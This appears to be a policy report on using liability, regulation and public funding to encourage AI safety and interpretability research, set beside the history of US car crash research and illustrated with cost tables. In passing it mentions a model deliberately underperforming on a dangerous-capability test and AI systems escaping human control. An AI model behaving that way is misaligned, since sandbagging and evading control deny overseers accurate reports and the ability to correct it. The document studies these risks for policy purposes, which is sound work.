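# Using regulation, liability and public funding to encourage research into safe and interpretable AI

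## Why firms and universities do too little AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm, or how to prevent it. Some researchers invent tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Others work on alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue the goals its designers intend. A large branch is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so that people can trace its behaviour to internal causes. Companies and universities do much of this work. The most important companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

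Economists and legal scholars give several reasons to expect less safety research than would be good for society. The main one is that most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Governments can try to increase the amount of research by making companies pay for the harm their systems cause, requiring them to carry out tests, or funding the research with public money. These tools address different causes of the shortfall, so a government that picks one without knowing the cause may get very little new knowledge.

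### Research and care

Taking care means applying known precautions, such as running an established test for hacking ability before releasing a model. Safety research develops new precautions, such as a way to catch a model that deliberately underperforms on that test. A law can increase one without the other. If a regulator requires every company to run the established test, care increases, but nobody has a new reason to look for a better test.

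In practice, the line between exploratory research and marginal improvement is blurred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training, began as research. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts much of the later work on it as marginal improvement to an established technique, not the exploratory research that a new approach to safety would need.

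The idea that AI safety needed its own research programme gained wide support in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the accompanying list of research priorities. They argued that AI was advancing fast enough for researchers to work on its benefit to society as well as its capability. Their technical questions were how to verify that a system meets its specification, how to make sure the specification is right, how to secure the system against attack, and how people could keep control of it once it was running.

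Interpretability became an aim because neural networks learn their behaviour from data, which produces a mass of numbers that no programmer wrote and nobody can read like ordinary code. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this makes failures hard to predict for both the company and its regulator.

The field also moved from philosophy to experiment. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history that counts events in the field, foundations and strategy fall from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This change made safety research more expensive, because experiments need models and computers.

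### What liability, regulation and subsidy do

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) shows how narrowly courts apply this standard, using the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way and ask whether they used well-established safety techniques. If so, a company can meet the standard without doing research to find new ones.

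Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. The company then does best by spending on prevention, including research, until another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected damages. Weil, who helped design a strict liability bill in Rhode Island, lists alignment and interpretability research among the measures such a rule would encourage.

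Regulation sets requirements before any harm occurs, so it does not depend on an injured person bringing a lawsuit. However, officials have to know what to require, and Weil objects that companies have little reason to do more than the rules demand. A subsidy, such as a grant or a tax credit, lowers the price of research. It works even where no court would find the company liable, but the state may pay for work the company would have done anyway.

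In most industries, customers, courts and regulators all push companies towards safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote in 2019, think this is why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market quickly, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expected each of the three pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. Courts struggle with diffuse harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Regulators lack technical knowledge, and AI companies can move abroad. Hardly any AI-specific regulation existed in 2019, so that part of the argument is dated, but the shortage of information remains. The analysis is also deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues do not believe this, and they expect other motives mostly to favour safety.

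### Harm to outsiders

A company will spend too little on preventing harm if other people bear the cost, which economists call an external cost. Customers harmed by a product can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, but people who never used it cannot put this pressure on the company. For example, biased software that predicts reoffending harms defendants, but the customer is the court system.

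Liability is the usual remedy, but it has a well-known limit: it doesn't deter a company from causing harm beyond what it can pay for. Such a company is called judgment-proof. Trout considered whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The large established companies almost certainly could, but many of the start-ups might not be able to. To his surprise, Trout concluded that this was not the industry's biggest problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash. His argument rests on intuition, and he works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the article. But even a company that can pay every claim may have too little reason to do safety research.

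### Spillovers and upfront costs

A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to firms or people who did not pay for it. Safety findings are ideas, so they are easy to copy. Trout cites evidence that spillovers are more common for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets. Exploratory research must also be paid for up front, and it costs the same whether the finding protects a thousand users or a billion.

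An invented example shows how these problems interact. Five companies of equal size sell similar models. A $12 million research project would reduce the expected harm from each company's models by $10 million. Of that, $4 million is harm to customers, who would pay for the improvement, and $6 million is harm to outsiders. The project is worthwhile for society because it would prevent $50 million of expected harm for $12 million.

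| Rules in force | Gain to the company that does the project | Cost to that company | Worth doing for the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | $4 million | $12 million | No |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $12 million | No |
| Subsidy of half the cost, no liability to outsiders | $4 million | $6 million | No |
| Strict liability and subsidy of half the cost | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |

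Strict liability makes the company count the $6 million of harm to outsiders that it had ignored, but not the $40 million that the project saves at the other four companies. With both policies in place, the project is worth its cost, although each company would still prefer to wait for a rival to do it and then copy the result. Secrecy would not solve this problem, because a company that hides its findings still saves only $10 million. If all five companies did the project in secret, they would spend $60 million to avoid $50 million of harm.

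The example also shows why the number of competitors matters. Under strict liability, a single company with the whole market would count the full $50 million. In the theoretical work that Trout reviews, more competition likewise means less output for each company, and so a smaller return on safety research that it must pay for up front. Evidence from other industries is thin. Farber and Martin found in 1986 that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted this. In theory, companies with very similar products may also compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it.

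Competition encourages companies to fix faults that customers notice. Chatbots that present invented facts as true constantly irritate customers and slow the adoption of AI in fields such as finance. A developer that solved this problem would win a great deal of business, so Trout has no doubt that companies invest heavily in it. Reducing the chance of a rare catastrophe brings no such reward, because customers do not see the difference, and a benefit that may be years away is worth little to a start-up under pressure to raise its revenue quickly.

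As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its only team working on the control of future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question's examples included frequent, smaller harms such as biased decisions, which he takes as a sign that catastrophic risk is the neglected part. This evidence suggests a shortfall but doesn't show how large it is, and Trout writes only that we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory research. He considers public grants essential and thinks compulsory insurance could help by pooling research in one body.

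### Racing

A race also discourages safety research because the research takes people, computing power and time that a company could have used to get ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this choice. Companies in the model compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Two of the model's starting assumptions are that companies see enormous value in arriving first and that an unsafe system might cause a catastrophe that hits everyone, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work.

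As more companies enter the race to build AGI, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the risk of catastrophe rises even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Past a critical number of companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the companies themselves. They race anyway because a company that dropped out would suffer just as much from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win.

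In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. In a market with few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because the companies have room to pursue both speed and safety, but in a crowded market it raises the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few companies are racing. Mergers, binding commitments to go slower, and a cautious public AGI project can each help in some circumstances. When one company makes a credible commitment to go slower, its rivals in the model slow down too.

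Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about commitments by one company. In Gan's model, rivals respond to such a commitment by slowing down only partly, and a rule that binds every company achieves much more. In the paper's illustrative example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule on speed would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

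A side result of Gan's model is that if every company had to raise safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, and the race continued, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. This is partly because, in the model, half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power yields about 1.6 times the learning. Gan assumes this relation rather than estimating it. If safety research responds more strongly to funding than this, a policy that pays for it would achieve more.

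Askell and colleagues doubted that the threat of lawsuits over the worst accidents could slow a race, since a court can only enforce a judgment if the legal system still works and the company can still pay after the accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also finds that companies race towards an expected loss, is more optimistic about well-designed liability. It argues that smaller accidents and extinction-level ones come from the same underlying failure of alignment, so a company that holds back a risky system for fear of ordinary damages also makes extinction less likely. The disagreement depends on whether both kinds of accident share a cause.

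These results are all theoretical and depend on how the race is modeled. Gan cites a two-company model by Fudenberg and Koh in which the companies won't race forever if the risk is high. Askell and colleagues write that being first may be worth less than companies think, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research.

### Why universities fall behind

Universities do not sell models, and they reward staff for publishing, so spillovers should be less of a problem for them than for firms. Other researchers also read safety papers. *Still a drop in the bucket*, a count by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

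Universities lack the AI models that safety researchers need to study. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five together with companies. The research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so the list does not cover every model. Still, industry's share has grown steadily for a decade, and the computing power behind the largest models now costs more than academic budgets can cover.

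Outsiders can study a company's model only as far as the company lets them. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an interface that lets users send inputs and receive outputs. This access is enough for many tests of behaviour but is little use for interpretability research, which needs the model's internal parameters. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. Academics can study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but Stanford HAI reports that the most capable models are the least transparent.

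Universities still publish more safety papers than companies do. In ETO's *AI safety* data for 2019–2024, Carnegie Mellon University has 646 articles, Tsinghua University has 588, and the leading company has 363. But that company's articles average about 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's. Citations are a crude measure, but the gap is consistent with the view that researchers with access to the models can study questions that others cannot.

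### How much safety research there is now

Estimates of safety's share of AI publications vary widely by source. ETO used a deliberately broad definition and put the share at about 2% for 2018–2023, or some 45,000 English-language articles. It identified them with a classifier trained on data labelled by keyword rules and similar shortcuts. ETO kept rules with at least 74% precision, so false positives are common enough to affect the count.

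A rough estimate from later ETO figures puts safety's share of AI research at just under 3%. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles in 2019–2024, which was 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. The rise from 2% may not be real, because ETO changed its underlying database between the two counts.

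The share is higher at the leading machine-learning conferences and has grown much faster there. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 1.5% of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2023 as safety research, and 8.3% of those accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026. Interpretability is the largest topic among these safety papers.

A rough estimate based on staff at organisations in the field puts the number of technical safety researchers in 2025 at the equivalent of about 600 full-time, twice as many as in 2022. That is too few people to have written 56,000 articles in six years, so ETO's count must include work by many others.

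Spending on safety is the hardest to measure. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, but no figure for safety. The 5% of computing power in Gan's model is an assumption. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 per person a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and a sensible budget would depend on how much risk each dollar of research removes.

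These figures are the baseline for judging any policy, but they are changing. The conference share rose more than fivefold in three years, so a tax credit that began in 2023 would have looked successful by 2026 even if it had achieved nothing. A policy should be measured by the additional research it produces, meaning research that would not have happened without it. The gap between 3% and 8% also shows how far a loose definition would let companies relabel ordinary product work as safety research to qualify for a benefit. To find out whether its spending worked, a government has to set the definition and record the trend before it starts paying.

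## How carmakers, insurers and universities came to study crashes

The long history of car crash research, mostly in the United States, shows how laws, lawsuits and public money affect safety research. Early American safety work dealt almost entirely with drivers and roads. Campaigners taught people to drive carefully, and engineers improved signs and road surfaces. Hardly anyone studied crashworthiness, a car's ability to protect its occupants in a crash.

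The army, carmakers, insurers and the federal government later funded research on that subject. The order in which they began helps show which pressures produced new knowledge and which mainly spread it.

### Accident reports and a safety car

Hugh DeHaven, an American inventor, survived a mid-air collision in 1917 while training as a military pilot. He blamed his worst injuries on the buckle of his safety belt, and came to believe that better design would let more people survive accidents. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, and founded the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell University's medical college. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave the project its first support, and the federal aviation safety board supplied accident data. Funding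 fell as World War II ended, and a family trust helped keep the aviation work going.

DeHaven founded a sister project for cars in 1953, according to the article *Safety in accidents*. The Army's Surgeon General and the National Institutes of Health paid for it. Ford and Chrysler added grants to this public funding so that the project could expand, according to the foreword of its *Preliminary Report Automobile Side Window Glass* (1958).

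Police officers filled in a special form and took photographs after each crash that injured someone, and doctors described the injuries. In *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities* (1958), Tourin used these reports to test the common belief that being "thrown clear" of a crash was safer. Among 7,337 people in 3,261 cars, 12.1% of those thrown out through an open door died, compared with 2.5% of those who stayed inside.

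That comparison exaggerates the danger, because doors open more often in violent crashes. Tourin calculated that 53 of the ejected people would have died, rather than 121, if they had faced the same risk as occupants of the same seats who stayed inside in equally severe crashes. Keeping everyone inside would therefore have prevented 68 of the 268 deaths in the sample, or about a quarter. Nationwide, that would have saved roughly 5,000 lives a year on rural roads alone.

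Carmakers responded to the project's early findings without waiting for a law. *How To Cut the Highway Toll in Half* (Bross, 1960) describes how they put stronger door locks on nearly all American cars built after 1955. The locks had done well in laboratory tests, but the accident reports showed that they were only about 25% better at holding doors shut in rollovers, which accounted for about half of the deaths among ejected people. Bross suspected that laboratories could not reproduce the forces of a rollover, and that the new fashion for hardtop cars had weakened the frame. Without independent field data, the companies could have gone on believing that they had solved the problem.

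Bross thought another quarter of an inch of steel might fix the locks. He also saw that a carmaker might not add it, because small changes in price or styling could lose it many sales. He therefore wanted legislation to protect any company that put safety first.

Insurers had reason to want every car to be safer, because they paid for injuries in cars of every make, whereas a carmaker gained only from making its own cars safer. In 1951 the insurance company Liberty Mutual joined Cornell in studying what causes injuries in crashes. They rebuilt a 1956 Ford with more than 60 protective features, including head restraints, a padded dashboard and doors that latched in three places. *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car* (2016), written by a curator at The Henry Ford, the museum that now owns the car, explains that the partners never planned to sell it and wanted to get the attention of the public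 and carmakers.

Research that helps one insurer also helps its rivals, so insurers paid for it jointly. In 1959 three associations representing 80% of the American car insurance market founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). For its first ten years it only funded other organisations, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. It became a research body in 1969 under William Haddon, a doctor who had just left his post as the first federal head of highway safety. The insurers' own laboratory work therefore began after federal regulation did.

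### What carmakers did before regulation

Carmakers did some serious research of their own in the 1950s. The Transportation Research Board, an advisory body on transport research, describes one project in *Safety Research for a Changing Highway Environment* (1990). General Motors (GM) wanted a steering column that would collapse in a frontal crash and absorb the force of the driver's body. A column that was too soft would not cushion the driver in a fast crash, and one that was too stiff would not help in a slow one. Nobody knew how much force a human chest could take until GM and Wayne State University tested embalmed cadavers on sleds.

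Federal rules required such steering columns from 1968. A later evaluation found that they reduced injuries from the steering wheel by 38%, and other work estimated that they reduced the risk of death in frontal crashes by 12%. GM had started the project in the late 1950s, before any federal standard for cars existed, so regulation cannot explain why it began. But the Transportation Research Board judges that safety research had little effect on most cars until the government set minimum standards.

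In 1956 Ford advertised a car with many safety features under the name "Lifeguard Design". The model did not sell, and the industry dropped safety from its advertising, according to *A Moment in Time*, a history published by the Federal Highway Administration (Weingroff, 2021). Carmakers treated the failure as proof that safety didn't sell, although one unsuccessful model is weak evidence about what buyers want.

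In 1965 Ford, GM and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, gave the University of Michigan $10 million to set up a highway safety institute. About $4 million went to a building and laboratories, and $6 million to research up to 1972. These figures come from an archive catalogue, SNAC's *University of Michigan. Transportation Research Institute*, which also describes the carmakers as "strongly lobbying for a federal program" at the time.

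By contrast, the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) says that carmakers had long blamed drivers and roads for accidents, and that the states had accepted this explanation. A University of Delaware history says that GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors used the same argument to resist the push for federal action.

The two accounts are consistent once we separate the two laws that Congress passed in 1966. The Highway Safety Act dealt with roads, drivers and state programmes, and authorised federal research. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act allowed the government to set binding standards for cars. Carmakers had supported work on roads and drivers for decades, as Weingroff notes, so a federal programme of that kind suited them, but they resisted control over their designs. SNAC's phrase could refer to either kind of programme, but it most likely refers to one for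 roads and drivers.

A scandal ended the resistance. The lawyer Ralph Nader had attacked the industry in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and GM's lawyers hired private detectives to look for material to discredit him. The story came out during Senate hearings on traffic safety, and GM's president had to apologise on national television. The Senate then passed the car safety bill 76 to 0, and the House passed it 317 to 0. The trade paper *Automotive News* complained that the law stripped the industry of its freedom, but John Bugas of Ford, who had represented the carmakers at the hearings, called it "constructive legislation".

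Nader believed that the industry paid for safety organisations as a cheap alternative to building safer cars. He was criticising groups that lectured drivers, but a sceptic could have said the same about the gift to Michigan. The gift still led to useful research. UMTRI, as the institute is now known, says its measurements of drivers' bodies were the basis for adult crash test dummies for nearly 40 years. The system of standard anchor points for child seats also grew out of its work. The carmakers had paid for permanent laboratories, which later attracted public grants and could study subjects the donors had not chosen.

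### What the 1966 law added

The Transportation Research Board calls the 1966 car safety law the main impetus for research on vehicle safety. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported that officials had until the end of January 1967 to publish standards that 1968 models would have to meet. The new agency, which later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued 29 standards and proposed 95 more within two years of its creation.

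Many of the early standards relied on expert judgement or on what the engineers' professional society already recommended, because there was no time to do research first. So at first the law mostly spread known precautions. The agency began its own research programme afterwards, because it needed tests to show whether a car met a standard. It usually set a level of performance and left the design to the companies, so much of its research went into crash test dummies and measuring how much force the human body can survive.

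NHTSA, the regulator, depended on the industry's science. Its first injury limits for frontal crashes built on research that GM had carried out or paid for. In 1988 NHTSA proposed a standard for side crashes that could cost up to $100 per car, or more than $1 billion a year. GM replied that the agency's new dummy was a poor guide to real injuries and offered different measures. The dispute was hard to settle because NHTSA was spending only about $2 million a year on injury research.

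The third brake light, mounted high in the middle of a car's rear, shows how much such research can return. NHTSA spent less than $5 million over about 20 years on the studies behind it. In a trial with taxis in Washington, rear-end collisions fell by more than half, and insurers found a similar effect in New York. After the light became compulsory, the first evaluation found a fall of 22% and the next 17%, about a third of the benefit seen in the taxi trials. Even so, NHTSA expected the light to prevent $910 million of property damage a year at a cost to buyers of $100 million.

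The federal government cut its spending on highway safety research from about $55 million a year between 1975 and 1981 to about $35 million a year afterward, adjusted for inflation. The cuts hurt long-term projects and the training of new researchers most. In 1989 federal and state research spending together came to about $70 million, or 0.1% of what crashes cost the country. The Transportation Research Board wanted more money for the field, and the two agencies that would have received much of it had paid for its review, but the fall in spending is documented.

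Companies continued their research during these years. The board thought the three biggest American carmakers together probably spent more than NHTSA on crashworthiness and injury research, but it could not confirm this because the companies kept the figures secret.

### Liability and the crash itself

Courts addressed crashworthiness later than Congress did. In 1968, a federal appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* that a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries collisions cause, because collisions are a foreseeable part of driving. The court rejected the argument that a carmaker owed nothing to a driver whose mistake caused a collision, since cars are not intended to be crashed. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering column into his head. He claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it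 had caused the collision.

Many other courts followed the ruling, which gave injured people and their lawyers a reason to examine how companies had made design decisions. In later cases, they brought out internal Ford and GM papers on the cost of safer fuel tanks. The ruling cannot explain the first wave of research, because it came two years after the safety law and about ten years after GM began work on its steering column. It also required only reasonable care, a standard that a company can often meet by using known precautions.

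Lawsuits and investigations have also led to research more directly, when a company in trouble agreed to pay for it.

### Research in place of a recall

In 1992 NHTSA began to investigate GM pickup trucks whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame, where a side impact could rupture them. The agency's engineers concluded that side crashes were slightly more likely to cause fatal fires in these trucks than in Ford's or Chrysler's, but that the risk was not unreasonable, and they advised closing the case. Federico Peña, the Secretary of Transportation, overruled them in October 1994. He said that 150 people had died in fires after crashes in these trucks and that 32 more would die. A recall could have cost GM more than $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Model for Government-Big 3 Relations*.

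Less than seven weeks later, Peña dropped the case in exchange for about $51 million in safety spending. NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation* (1995) contains the full agreement.

| Purpose | GM's commitment |
|---|---|
| Research on vehicle fires | $10 million |
| Research on crash test dummies | $6.5 million |
| Research on burns and other severe injuries | $5 million |
| Computer models of injuries | $5 million |
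| Research on impaired drivers | $5 million |
| Public education, mainly on seat belts and drink-driving | $11.855 million |
| Child safety seats | $8 million |
| Total | $51.355 million |

Research therefore received $31.5 million, or about 61%. GM had to give the results of the fire research and the four other research programmes to NHTSA for publication, and neither the company nor its contractors could keep any proprietary interest in them. Rival carmakers could use the findings free of charge. This kind of spillover can discourage a company from doing research, but the agreement made it one of the research's purposes.

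The agreement also required the research spending to be new, so GM could not count anything it had budgeted or planned before December 1994. GM had to certify this and report every year. It could count staff time and the use of its facilities, which left some room to relabel existing costs as new spending, but not general overheads. GM proposed the projects, and NHTSA could not unreasonably refuse a proposal that fitted the agreed subjects.

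Much of GM's commitment depended on the government supporting similar work at about the same level. The trade publication WardsAuto put the government's planned contribution at $27 million, about a third of the joint total.

Consumer groups called the deal "unprincipled and irresponsible". GM did not have to repair any of the trucks, about five million of which were still on the road, and it paid roughly a twentieth of what a recall might have cost. The trucks' owners and passengers faced the danger, while the research would benefit other people years later.

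Peña argued that the settlement would save hundreds of lives, far more than a recall, and that is more than a recall would have saved even if it had prevented all 32 deaths he had predicted. But child seats and seat-belt campaigns, which apply known precautions, would save lives soonest, so his argument does not show that the research was worth the money. A better defence is that the recall might never have happened. WardsAuto reported that the Justice Department had told Peña he would lose in court. If that advice was right, refusing the $51 million settlement would have achieved very little.

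One clause looks like a mistake whichever side was right. If the government opened a new investigation into the same defect, GM's remaining commitments would lapse, so the regulator would lose research money by investigating.

### Toyota's research money

Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 after reports that some had accelerated without the driver's intention. In 2011 the company opened a safety research centre in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and promised it $50 million over five years. Its three outside partners were the transport institutes of the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, and the research institute of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The University of Michigan's *UMTRI collaborates with Toyota on new safety research center* (2011) does not connect the centre with the recalls, so the link is inferred from the timing.

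The terms were looser than GM's. A Toyota engineer ran the centre and said the company intended to publish "as much of the research as possible". The first subjects were distracted drivers, the protection of children, teenagers and older people, and data on how well new safety systems worked. These subjects were worthwhile, but none was the fault that had got Toyota into trouble. A company that chooses its own research after a scandal can avoid the most embarrassing questions.

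Toyota also settled a class action by car owners, which created a fund for safety research and education. *Toyota Settlement to Fund Auto Safety Research* (Automotive Fleet, 2014) reported that the University of Iowa won three grants from the fund, worth $17.2 million in total. One study looked at how younger and older drivers accelerate and slow down, which was much closer to the original complaint. Not all of the $17.2 million went to research, because part of it funded a publicity campaign meant to reach 90% of American adults.

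Settlements like this can produce a large sum quickly, but they come after people have been hurt, and the money eventually runs out. GM's terms on publication and new spending would be a good starting point for an AI settlement, but the regulator should not have to give up the right to investigate again.

### Which pressure mattered most

Regulation probably did the most to make cars safer. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* credits the federal standards of 1968–1984 and later voluntary changes by carmakers with most of the fall in death rates that came from better vehicles. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012.

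Seat belts, which Ford was already selling in the 1950s, saved more than half of those lives. In Michigan, fewer than 20% of people in front seats wore them until a 1985 law made it compulsory, after which more than 60% did. The law was very successful at getting people to take more care, but it required little new knowledge about crashes, so the number of lives saved is a poor measure of how much research a law has produced.

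The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that the standards had saved lives. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he argued that people in safer cars drive less carefully, and that fewer deaths inside cars were offset by more pedestrian deaths and more accidents overall. Kahane's method cannot fully rule out this effect, because for features such as seat belts it measures the risk of death once a crash has happened. But the Transportation Research Board cites three later studies that found the crashworthiness standards together reduced deaths and injuries. Some drivers may take more risks in safer cars without cancelling the whole benefit.

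The best-known evidence on liability comes from *The Liability Maze*, a 1991 book on lawsuits and innovation. John Graham, who also served on the Transportation Research Board's committee, studied a series of safety improvements and found little evidence that the threat of lawsuits had been necessary. He thought regulation, buyers, bad publicity and engineers' professional standards would have led to most of the improvements anyway, though lawsuits may have made some happen sooner. Murray Mackay, a British crash researcher, argued that fear of lawsuits discouraged American carmakers from trying new designs. Case studies like these cannot show what would have happened without liability, and the bad publicity on Graham's list often came from lawsuits.

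The influence of buyers depended on information. Those who ignored Ford's safety features in 1956 had no way to compare them with those of other cars. IIHS began publishing crash test ratings in 1995, and about half of the first vehicles it tested rated marginal or poor. Since the 2013 model year, virtually every vehicle has earned a good rating in that test. IIHS is reporting its own success, and federal standards also became stricter over the period, but ratings followed the same pattern after it introduced tests for side crashes and roof strength.

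Ratings also encouraged companies to improve what the test measured. After carmakers strengthened the driver's side to do well in a new frontal test, IIHS added a separate test for the passenger's side to encourage the same protection there. A fixed test mainly rewards the use of known designs, so the tester has to keep doing research to set harder tests.

Public money paid for the first systematic accident data, and some companies did original research that the law didn't require. Regulation created a lasting demand for tests and spread good designs to every car. Insurers and buyers then pushed companies beyond the legal minimum. The effect of liability is the hardest to separate from the others, except where a settlement specified the research.

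### When cooperation slowed research

The Michigan institute and IIHS both depended on competitors sharing the cost of research. But competitors can also cooperate to avoid research. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and the Automobile Manufacturers Association, which had helped pay for the Michigan institute. The companies had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging each other. According to the department, they had also agreed not to compete in developing these controls or fitting them to cars.

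Such an agreement removes the reward for inventing a new device, because no company will fit it before the others do. It also leaves regulators with no example to cite when they ask for cleaner cars. The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting the charge, under a court decree that banned such agreements. Strict emission targets, which forced companies to develop new technology, came soon afterwards.

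The allegation never went to trial, so nobody established how much work the agreement had delayed. It still suggests a useful limit on agreements to do joint AI safety research. Companies could share the cost and publish the results, as the carmakers did at Michigan, while each remained free to introduce a new precaution before its rivals.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers are in a similar position to carmakers in the 1950s. Buyers cannot easily compare the safety of their products, the companies own many of the best laboratories, and one company's findings would help the others. To set a standard for AI, a regulator would also need good tests, and might have to get them from the companies it regulates, as NHTSA did.

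The largest difference between studying crashes and studying harms from AI is in the data. Crashes were killing about 45,000 Americans a year around 1990, and NHTSA has recorded every fatal crash since 1975. Crashes were common enough for Cornell to discover the failure of the new door locks within about five years of their introduction. Some harms from AI, such as biased decisions, may be frequent enough to study in this way if someone collects the reports. But researchers cannot wait for thousands of catastrophes caused by systems that escape human control and then compare the victims with the survivors.

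Knowledge about crashes also stays useful for longer than knowledge about AI models. The human skull can withstand the same force as it could in 1960, so the measurements made at Wayne State remained useful for decades. AI researchers have to check whether a finding about one model is still true of the next, and developers replace their models in far less time than the 20 years it took to develop a brake light.

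Crash researchers also didn't need the manufacturer's permission. Liberty Mutual could take a Ford apart and rebuild it, the insurers could fit brake lights to 600 taxis in New York, and IIHS can crash a new car to see what happens to the dummy. By contrast, nobody can buy a copy of the most capable AI models or look inside one unless the developer agrees, and the developer can refuse service to anyone whose tests it dislikes.

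## Choosing a liability rule that makes research pay

Nobody knows how much lawsuits added to car safety research, and the first lawsuits against developers of general-purpose AI are recent. Lawmakers who want liability to encourage research therefore have to rely mostly on economic theory. As Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), negligence is the dominant rule, and the law reserves strict liability for especially dangerous activities. The two rules can lead a company to take the same precautions but give it very different incentives to look for better ones.

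### The Hand formula and the price of a discovery

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. He wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so economists usually take P to be the reduction in probability that the precaution would bring.

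Under strict liability the court makes no such comparison. The company makes it instead, by choosing the precautions that minimise its own total cost:

C = x + p(x) × L

Here x is spending on precautions and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending. A company that can pay for all the harm will spend as much on precautions as a court that applied Hand's test perfectly would require. The rules differ in who pays for the accidents that still happen: the victims under negligence, the company under strict liability.

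Research adds another cost, r, but it can make a known precaution cheaper or find a better one, so the total becomes r + x + p(x, r) × L. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of harm. A known filter costs $3 million and cuts the chance to 2%, preventing $6 million of expected harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. The company can choose between two research projects, each costing $1 million. One would cut the filter's cost to $1.5 million. The other would produce a better filter that costs $4 million and cuts the chance of harm to 0.5%.

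| Choice | Company's total cost under negligence | Company's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| No research | $3 million | $7 million |
| Cheaper version of the known filter | $2.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Better but more expensive filter | $5 million | $6 million |

The strict liability column also shows the total cost to society, which is lowest with the better filter. Under negligence, the better filter is the company's worst choice, because the company pays for research that raises the standard it must meet. Once the filter exists, the company must use it under Hand's test, since spending an extra $1 million prevents another $3 million of expected harm.

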